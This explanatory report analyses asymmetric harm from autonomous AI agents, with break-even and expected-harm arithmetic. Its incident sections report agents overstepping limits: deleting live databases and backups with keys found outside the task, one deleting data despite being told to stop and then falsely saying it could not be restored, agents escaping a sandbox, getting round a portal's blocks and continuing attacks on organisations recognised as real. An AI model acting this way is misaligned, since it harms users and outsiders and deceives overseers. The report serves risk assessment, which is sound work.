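# Asymmetric harms from autonomous AI agents

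## What asymmetric harm means for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, with little or no human action between steps. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. Tools connect its output to other software, so it can send an email, run a command or move money. Agents are still used mostly for software development. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software development accounted for 90% of downloads, with financial and administrative tools also popular.

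Asymmetric harm is harm that can far exceed the gain from the task that caused it, and its only known limit is everything the agent can reach. The same access that lets an agent save an office worker half an hour may also let it erase the records the office needs to run. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to real systems has to weigh that possibility, and the agent's usual performance is a poor predictor of it.

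### How an agent works

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes an agent as "a model embedded in a loop with tools". Suppose a company wants an agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. A controlling program sends the model the request and a list of the tools it can use. The model produces a plan and then a tool call, which is one action through software, such as a query that lists customers who share an email address. The program runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money. The agent may make fifty calls to merge the duplicates without anyone at the company looking at any of the steps.

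Each call the agent makes runs with someone's credentials, such as an employee's password or a company-issued key. The database checks that the credentials are valid but cannot check whether anyone at the company would have approved the command. The agent can therefore do anything those credentials allow.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control people keep. At the bottom of the scale, the program prints the model's output, and the model has no influence on what the program does next. In a multi-step agent, people choose which functions exist, and the system determines which of them to run, when and how. At the top, the model writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises with each step up, and that developers should not build systems that can write and run code beyond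 predefined constraints. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so the practical question for them is which constraints apply to that code.

### A wrong answer and a wrong action

If a chatbot gives an employee the wrong command for cleaning up a database, the employee may spot the error, ask a colleague, or try the command on a copy first. An agent that produces the same command also runs it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) treats this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

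Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, make the same point by comparing agents with a bank's credit model. The model outputs a number, and there is usually time to review it before an error causes anyone to lose money. With an agent, there may be no such delay. The quantity to measure is then the consequence of the action rather than the size of the error, because one wrong character in a file path can matter more than a confused essay.

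A wrong answer can do harm only if someone acts on it. Stein observes that a faulty agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but can do nothing further by itself. Such agents are becoming less typical. Stein estimates that the share of tool use that went to "action" tools, which directly change something outside the model, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimates are based on downloads, which don't show whether agents then called the tools, so the direction of the change is more certain than the exact figures.

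The problem gets worse the longer an agent runs. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contrasts chatbots, where a person is in the loop, with agents that can work on a problem for "hours, days".

### The four forms of asymmetry

The benefit of a task is limited, however well an agent does it. Merging duplicate customer records, for example, might save 20 dollars of staff time. The possible loss depends instead on the blast radius, which is the set of systems, data and people that one action or one agent can affect. If the password that permits merging customer records also permits deleting them and gives access to billing records, a 20-dollar job puts all of those records at risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United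 States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar scenario. For convenience, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

Destruction is also quicker than repair. A deletion can finish in seconds, as it did at PocketOS, a software company whose case the next section describes. Rebuilding records from old backups and email threads can take months, while the business has to keep running. Some harm can't be repaired at all. Banks hold capital to cover losses from bad loans, but, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, holding a reserve can't undo a data leak.

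The person or organisation that deploys an agent gets the benefit, while the damage may fall on customers or outsiders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how in July 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the intrusion without knowing where it came from. A deployer that counts only its own losses will miss such harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026), for example, defines harm as a fall in value to the agent's owner. That is sensible for a company protecting itself, but it leaves out harm to everyone else. An older paper, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm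 an agent causes.

The last asymmetry is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and an attacker sends 100, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming each message's chance is independent. Real attackers do better because they learn from the messages that failed.

Asymmetric harm predates AI. An administrator with the right password can wipe a database, and a badly written script can do so in seconds. But a script repeats the same commands under the same conditions, whereas an agent may take different actions on identical prompts, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, so a successful trial run is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Stein argues that agents also act faster than employees and more like one another, because they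 share similar training. Agents therefore reduce the delays and differences between people that used to limit such harm.

### The break-even failure rate

How reliable does an agent have to be before it is worth using? Let G be the gain from a task that goes well, L the loss from a task that ends in serious harm, and p the fraction of tasks that end that way. The average result per task is

(1 − p)G − pL

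and deployment pays only if this is positive. Rearranging, G must exceed p(G + L), which gives

p < G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, the frequency of serious harm at which the agent's expected loss equals its expected gain.

If G is 20 dollars in the customer database example and losing the data would cost the company 2 million dollars, the break-even rate is 20 / 2,000,020, or about 1 in 100,000. Even an agent that avoids this loss 99.9% of the time would lose the company about 1,980 dollars per task on average.

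Doing more tasks does not change the condition on p, because gains and expected losses both grow in proportion to volume. A hundred thousand successful merges earn 2 million dollars, but at the break-even rate the company should also expect one disaster in that number of tasks.

The requirement looks even stricter for single actions. If each of T steps has a chance h of causing serious harm, Nagaraj and Lee write the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T. For a fifty-step task to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, the chance at each step must be below about 1 in 5 million.

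These figures depend heavily on L, the average loss across serious failures. Most failures will not destroy everything within reach. If 1 serious failure in 100 costs the full 2 million dollars and the other 99 cost 500 dollars each, the average loss is 20,495 dollars and the break-even rate rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the worst case. This is tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes so costly that they dominate the average loss. A company that had seen only the 500-dollar failures would set its break-even rate far too high, at about 1 in 26.

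The break-even failure rate also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would bear only $100,000 of the $2 million loss and its customers the rest, its own break-even rate is about 1 in 5,000. The company could then profit from an agent that fails nearly twenty times as often as the break-even rate for everyone's losses combined.

### The four causes of harm

Harm from an agent can start in four ways, and the remedies discussed below do not work equally well against all of them.

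The simplest way an agent can cause asymmetric harm is by mistake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that treats a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. People also make mistakes when they set agents up. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists retry loops with no limit and instructions as broad as "resolve all complaints".

An agent may instead pursue its goal beyond what anyone authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Unlike a mistake, this action serves the stated goal, but by means the user would have refused. Anthropic distinguishes such "overeager" behaviour from that of a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which the company wrote that it was not seeing in practice at the time. The two have much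 in common for whoever has to contain the damage, since in both the agent exceeds its authority without an outsider's help.

The third cause is hijacking by an outsider, usually through prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a phishing email might cause an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware.

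Finally, users may deliberately use an agent to do harm. Misuse is discussed below only where it bears on the other three causes, such as when the same access allows both mistakes and abuse. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent can delete them because it has write access to the whole file system. With that access, it could also delete them by mistake.

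Anthropic's engineers list the causes of dangerous actions and conclude that the defence is to block the action, whatever caused it. They are right that blocking doesn't depend on the cause, but estimating how often harm will occur does. Tests can sample ordinary mistakes, but the frequency of hijacking depends on attackers, who can change their methods after the tests are over.

### What "hard to bound" means

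No one can set a reliable upper limit on the worst loss an agent could cause, or on how often it would happen. A figure such as the 2 million dollars above is a guess about how far the damage would spread, and the failure rate used with it is also a guess.

The obvious limit on the worst loss is everything the agent can reach, but deployers often do not know what that includes. Nagaraj and Lee compare an agent's unused permissions to a bank's undrawn credit lines, which look harmless until customers draw on them all at once in a crisis. An attacker may likewise use permissions that the agent has never needed. Other systems may also rely on the agent's output, so an error can spread beyond the systems its own credentials can access.

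The record of how often agents fail seriously is thin because such failures are rare, and it goes out of date when developers change the model or attackers change their approach. Agents may also behave differently under evaluation. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, because the probabilities themselves are unknown, unlike those in a game of dice. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the company in the example runs 12,500 tasks a year with an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, ten times the break-even rate, it still has a better than one in four chance of getting through its first year without a disaster. The company can't reduce the failure rate to zero either, since no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,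 and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report.

The two unknowns, how often harmful actions occur and how much loss each one causes, can also get worse together. A single attack may make harmful actions more likely, widen what they affect, and suppress the logs that would have allowed a quick repair. When this happens, the usual formula for expected harm, which multiplies average frequency by average loss, underestimates the harm.

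The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The arithmetic supports the emphasis on containment, though some deployers will find the advice too strict. If the company could limit the worst loss from a merge to 2,000 dollars instead of 2 million, its break-even rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which it could begin to check with a few hundred trial runs.

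## What agents have broken so far

Nobody has counted how often agents cause serious harm, so most of the evidence comes from single cases. The best-documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When it found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company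 that hosted PocketOS's systems.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a key that Railway's system would accept. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the live database that customers depended on and its backups. The newest copy Crane could still reach was three months old.

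PocketOS's customers, car rental firms, bore much of the loss. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts had disappeared. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and said PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days.

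Press accounts differ on the agent's task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) described it as infrastructure optimisation and reported that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The article cites Crane's post, which contains neither detail. Railway's account also supports Crane's version. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it found the key on the user's machine.

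The accounts also disagree about how much data was recovered. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and a month after the deletion, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that some of it was permanently lost. Both statements fit Crane's first post, written while Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he posted an update, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026): "They have recovered the data (thank God!)." Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Crane and Railway, who were in a position to know, therefore agree that the data came back, though only Railway says that nothing is missing.

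Railway could recover the data because it keeps off-site copies in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane did not know whether these copies could help him, so for more than a day he had to treat the loss as permanent. A slightly different deletion might have been harder to reverse. In a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same rescue after erasing data inside a database but leaving the volume in place. Someone replied that this case and Crane's were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards had covered the deletion of a whole volume.

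Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs. Its website already had that delay for volumes that people deleted by hand.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not match the process that led to the command. It is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, and Crane confirms that they match Cursor's documented rules and his own project's. The agent deleted the volume despite having these rules.

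### Other cases of lost data

A similar case occurred nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. By his account on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes, and it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would keep test databases separate from live ones. The false report could also have caused harm, since a user who believed it might have started rebuilding by hand or overwritten the remaining data.

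In a case reported on 30 July 2026, a developer had deliberately connected an agent to the live database, whereas the PocketOS agent found its own way to the production system. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking some pages of a website and let an agent running Claude Opus 5 run commands and fix problems with the database. One command called a tool that compares database designs and needs an empty scratch database to work in. The agent gave the tool the address of the live database, and the tool wiped that database.

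The agent damaged all 22 database tables in about ten minutes, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on software tools. It then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources restored most of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site. It was a personal project, so few other people were harmed. The developer's post is the only evidence for the case.

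Agents can also delete data during tasks that have nothing to do with databases. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case from November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he learned from Claude's message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

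The largest reported loss of work is the least certain case. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The original footage survived, but the backup system failed, so the season has to be re-edited from scratch.

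The season was lost, but nobody has shown that an agent deleted it, and TV4 disputes that one did. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted independently. Later the same day, TV4 announced that, according to its investigation, the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. Mastiff declined to comment. "The human factor" could include an employee giving an agent too much access, but TV4 ruled out AI in the same statement. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

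### Harm to outsiders

In all these cases, the person or company that lost data had chosen to use an agent or had hired a firm that used one. Two disclosures in 2026 concerned organisations that had no part in the work.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran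 the tests.

In the most serious of the three incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model extracted passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

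Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told to attack and had been misinformed about their surroundings. That explains how the attacks began, but is less convincing as a reason they continued. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and none of the runs stopped. The research model stopped when its reasoning reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish it.

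Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also arranged to discuss an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI models. For these tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its public models. It argues that those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

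On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test when it visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests for information, but the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information consisted of "aggregate health statistics and internal file names", and that the company had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

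The harm was small compared with other recent Australian breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including one in 2024 that exposed the health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company responsible for the data into administration. But the government still had to find out how much the agent had reached, and the Australian public pays for much of the response. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform.

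The government also learned of the intrusion late. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, which it did by emailing a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

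Agents can harm outsiders without breaking into anything. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that in July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website during test tasks. Anthropic disclosed the case in October. The Insider reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's agents also submitted 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Such websites accept submissions from anyone, so limiting the agent's passwords would not have prevented either event. Police officers and visa officials may have to spend time on the false information.

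### How far to trust the record

The cases show that commercially available agents have caused serious losses during routine work, and that agents being tested have harmed organisations that did not know about the test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises that the two disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic show that the risk is real but do not establish a pattern across the industry.

These cases don't show how likely such a loss is, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 publicly reported cases of damage by agents between January and November 2025. If agents had carried out a million comparable tasks in that period, the rate would be about 1 in 37,000, and if they had carried out a billion, it would be about 1 in 37 million. The company in the earlier example would break even at about 1 in 100,000, so it should refuse the agent at the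 higher rate and could accept it at the lower one, but it can't tell from the reports which rate is closer to the true one.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it includes the total number of runs. Six of 141,006 were harmful, or about 1 in 23,500. But in these tests the model was instructed to attack and ran without its usual safeguards, and four of the six harmful runs shared one faulty set-up. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that merges customer records will destroy them. Controlled tests, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, also count the uneventful runs, and a later section covers what can be learned from them.

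Public reports also over-represent harm that is easy to notice. A company finds out within minutes that its database is gone, but the organisations in the Anthropic and Medicare cases did not know that anyone had broken in. The agent's developer discovered both cases by searching its own logs. A business that uses an agent may not keep such logs, or may never search them. Companies also have little reason to publish problems that they fixed quickly. Halamish and Tokarev think that leaked passwords and excessive permissions are especially under-reported for this reason.

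The people who describe a case usually have a stake in it. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's account of the deletion also promotes its own agent products. OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their own models' conduct. An account is more reliable when parties with opposing interests agree on it. Crane and Railway agree on the main facts of the PocketOS deletion, and OpenAI and the Australian government agree on the Medicare intrusion. The developer's account of the Opus 5 deletion has no such support, although a developer has little to gain from inventing such a mistake.

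Public incident databases add little independent evidence, because they mostly collect what others have published. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Railway API*, links to three reports and says that the deletion "reportedly" happened. The OECD's monitor labels its summary of the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), as AI-generated. Multiple articles based on the same post count as only one account, and each retelling can introduce errors, as Business Today's description of the PocketOS task did.

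The largest count comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who work for Cyera, a company that sells data-security software. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases of damage by agents, including 188 in which an agent directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. Elsewhere in their article, they define the 188 differently, as cases that involved corporate production systems. Their categories contain 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218 rather than 344 or 188.

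Some of the entries are also doubtful. Three incidents that the article calls separate each led to a bill of $47,000, so they may be versions of one story. In another entry, a Sears customer-service system exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database, which was a data storage fault rather than an agent's action. Several more rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The article is useful as a list of leads, but its figure of 188 is not a reliable count of confirmed incidents.

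Halamish and Tokarev also found that reports rose sharply from December 2025, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. If they are right, the rise came from more people using agents and is not evidence that each task became more dangerous.

### The comparison with human error

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a spare database server. The engineer meant to empty a directory on the spare but ran the command on the main server instead. When the engineer stopped it a second or two later, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left. GitLab then discovered that its regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing. It recovered from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose.

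According to GitLab's public review, the site was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost six hours of database changes. The loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The permanent losses were probably worse than in the PocketOS case. In both cases, someone or something mistook a live system for one that was safe to change, a single command did the damage in seconds, the normal backups were useless, and a copy made for another purpose made recovery possible.

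One difference is that the agents' actions were further removed from their tasks. The GitLab engineer had decided to delete something and chose the wrong server, so a colleague who knew the plan could have seen the danger. Nothing in the PocketOS task called for deleting a volume, and Crane had not given the agent a key for that purpose. A manager judging the risk from the task description would have missed it. Baude could hardly have expected that correcting page numbers would put his syllabus at risk.

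Agents also let people without specialist training make such mistakes. At a company like GitLab, the people who can run commands on a main database server are usually engineers who understand what those commands do. Abdelwahab writes that Railway built its system for engineers, but that many of its customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience. Some users who responded to Crane's post on X blamed him for trusting an agent with important work. That may be fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk, because people will keep making the same choice.

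Abdelwahab also claims that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The evidence is mixed. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after its own reasoning had identified the target as real. But the agent that wiped the 22 tables and the one that deleted Baude's notes both stopped and reported the damage, and Anthropic's research model ended its attack without being told to. In these three cases, as at GitLab, stopping came too late to prevent the harm.

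For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the relevant comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the work. An agent that makes fewer serious mistakes per task than an employee could be the safer choice for any one task, but these cases don't show how often either makes them. The total also depends on the number of tasks. If an agent makes half as many serious mistakes per task but the company gives it ten times as many tasks, the company should expect five times as many serious mistakes.

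## Putting figures on the gain and the possible loss

A company deciding whether to use an agent has to compare the expected gain with the expected loss, preferably both in dollars per task. The gain can be hard to estimate even at software companies, which already use agents heavily and keep detailed records of their work. Those records mostly count activity, such as the number of code changes, and activity can grow much faster than value.

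### The evidence on gains

One of the largest measured gains comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those active for at least three months, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

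AI doesn't account for all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of the effect fell to 1.46 times. Two methods that compared developers only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller average effects, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was a favourable case, though, because it didn't limit developers' use of AI tools. The gain was also larger in newer code, at about 44% in projects started since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance.

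The gain also became more expensive. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from 42 dollars per developer in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026, or about 19 dollars per pull request, not counting anyone's time.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare how much code they wrote with how much software they released. As developers adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by up to 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 30%. Developers also published more new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

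Part of the gap between 180% and 30% comes from what the researchers could measure. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for unattended agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, so the fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%, which still leaves most of the gap.

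### Why activity overstates value

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, test it and decide whether to release it. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that extra code achieves little without extra human work. Suppose code A and human effort H matter equally in producing finished software Y, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

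Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code, A, doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise Y by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the gain from extra code alone has an upper limit with any weights.

Counts of activity also leave out work that agents create for other people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and a growing share of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that their checks do not show the value of the added code. Reviewing a smaller share of changes gives people fewer chances to catch a harmful one, so the process that produced the gain may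 also have increased the possible loss.

Engineers' own estimates have a similar gap. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey in which 67 respondents explained how they had lost time when using coding agents, and 49% of them described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or low-quality. Respondents who named such losses still reported saving a median of nine hours in the past week, the same as other respondents. But the question covered only each person's own tool, not the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

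Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring value. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and estimated what each piece of work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimated value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic uses these prices to compare tasks and warns against taking them as literal dollar amounts. It also could not observe whether anyone used the work. Users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task achieved partial success or better in over 90% of sessions, but only about 30% showed firm evidence of full success, such as passing tests. The freelance price of a job is a poor estimate of the gain if the job may not have succeeded.

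A company can estimate the gain better by taking the value of finished work that it needed anyway and subtracting the cost of getting it. In the customer database example, merging duplicates saves half an hour of staff time, worth 20 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. If an employee spends ten minutes checking the result and the model costs a dollar to run, the gain falls to about 12 dollars. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume a gain of 20 dollars after such costs.

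### The expected-harm formula

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount outstanding. If a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting on 100,000 dollars and the bank would recover 40%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100,000, or 1,200 dollars. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this calculation to agents:

EH = PHA × SGH × BR

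Two of the factors have formulas of their own:

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

| Symbol | Meaning for an agent | Counterpart for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| EH | Expected harm per task | Expected loss |
| PHA | Probability of at least one harmful action during the task | Probability of default |
| h | Probability that a single action is harmful | None |
| T | Number of actions in the task that could do harm | None |
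| SGH | Severity, or the loss that remains after recovery, here per system | Share of the debt lost |
| ψ (psi) | Share of the damage that the company recovers | Recovery rate |
| BR | Blast radius, here the number of systems affected | Amount outstanding |

The recovered share ψ is the probability that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. A backup adds little to ψ if nobody knows how to restore it, or if the company overwrites it before discovering the damage.

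Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of actions nearly doubles the probability of harm when h is small, so risk grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. They incorrectly write that the probability more than doubles.

Suppose the company in the example gives its agent a job that takes 200 actions and gains 20 dollars. That is a long job, since Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session had about four turns with around ten actions each. Assume that each action has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm. The probability of harm during the task is then

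PHA = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^200 ≈ 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

If a harmful action does 125,000 dollars of damage to each system and the company recovers 60% of it, the severity is 125,000 × 0.4, or 50,000 dollars per system. The agent's password opens ten systems, and the harmful action affects all of them. The expected harm is

EH = 0.0002 × 50,000 × 10 = 100 dollars per task.

The company would lose a net 80 dollars per task on average. Over 12,500 tasks a year, it would gain 250,000 dollars and expect to lose 1.25 million.

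If the password opened only one system, the expected harm would be 10 dollars per task, leaving the company 10 dollars ahead. With two systems, the company would break even. The expected harm would also fall to 10 dollars if the password still opened all ten systems but h were one in 10 million instead of one in a million. But checking such a small h would take an enormous number of trials, as the next section explains, while the company can count the systems a password opens.

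### Why the product misleads

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. For agents, they often rise together because a single attack can worsen all three, which bankers call wrong-way risk.

The effect can be large even if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 task in 100 involves a hostile message:

| | Ordinary task (99%) | Task under attack (1%) | Average |
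|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000199 |
| Severity per system | $40,000 | $100,000 | $40,600 |
| Systems affected | 1 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Expected harm | $4 | $10,000 | $104 |

A company that multiplied the averages in the first three rows would get an average loss of about 9 dollars and conclude that the agent was worth using for a gain of 20 dollars. The true average loss is 104 dollars, nearly twelve times as much. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of tasks under attack.

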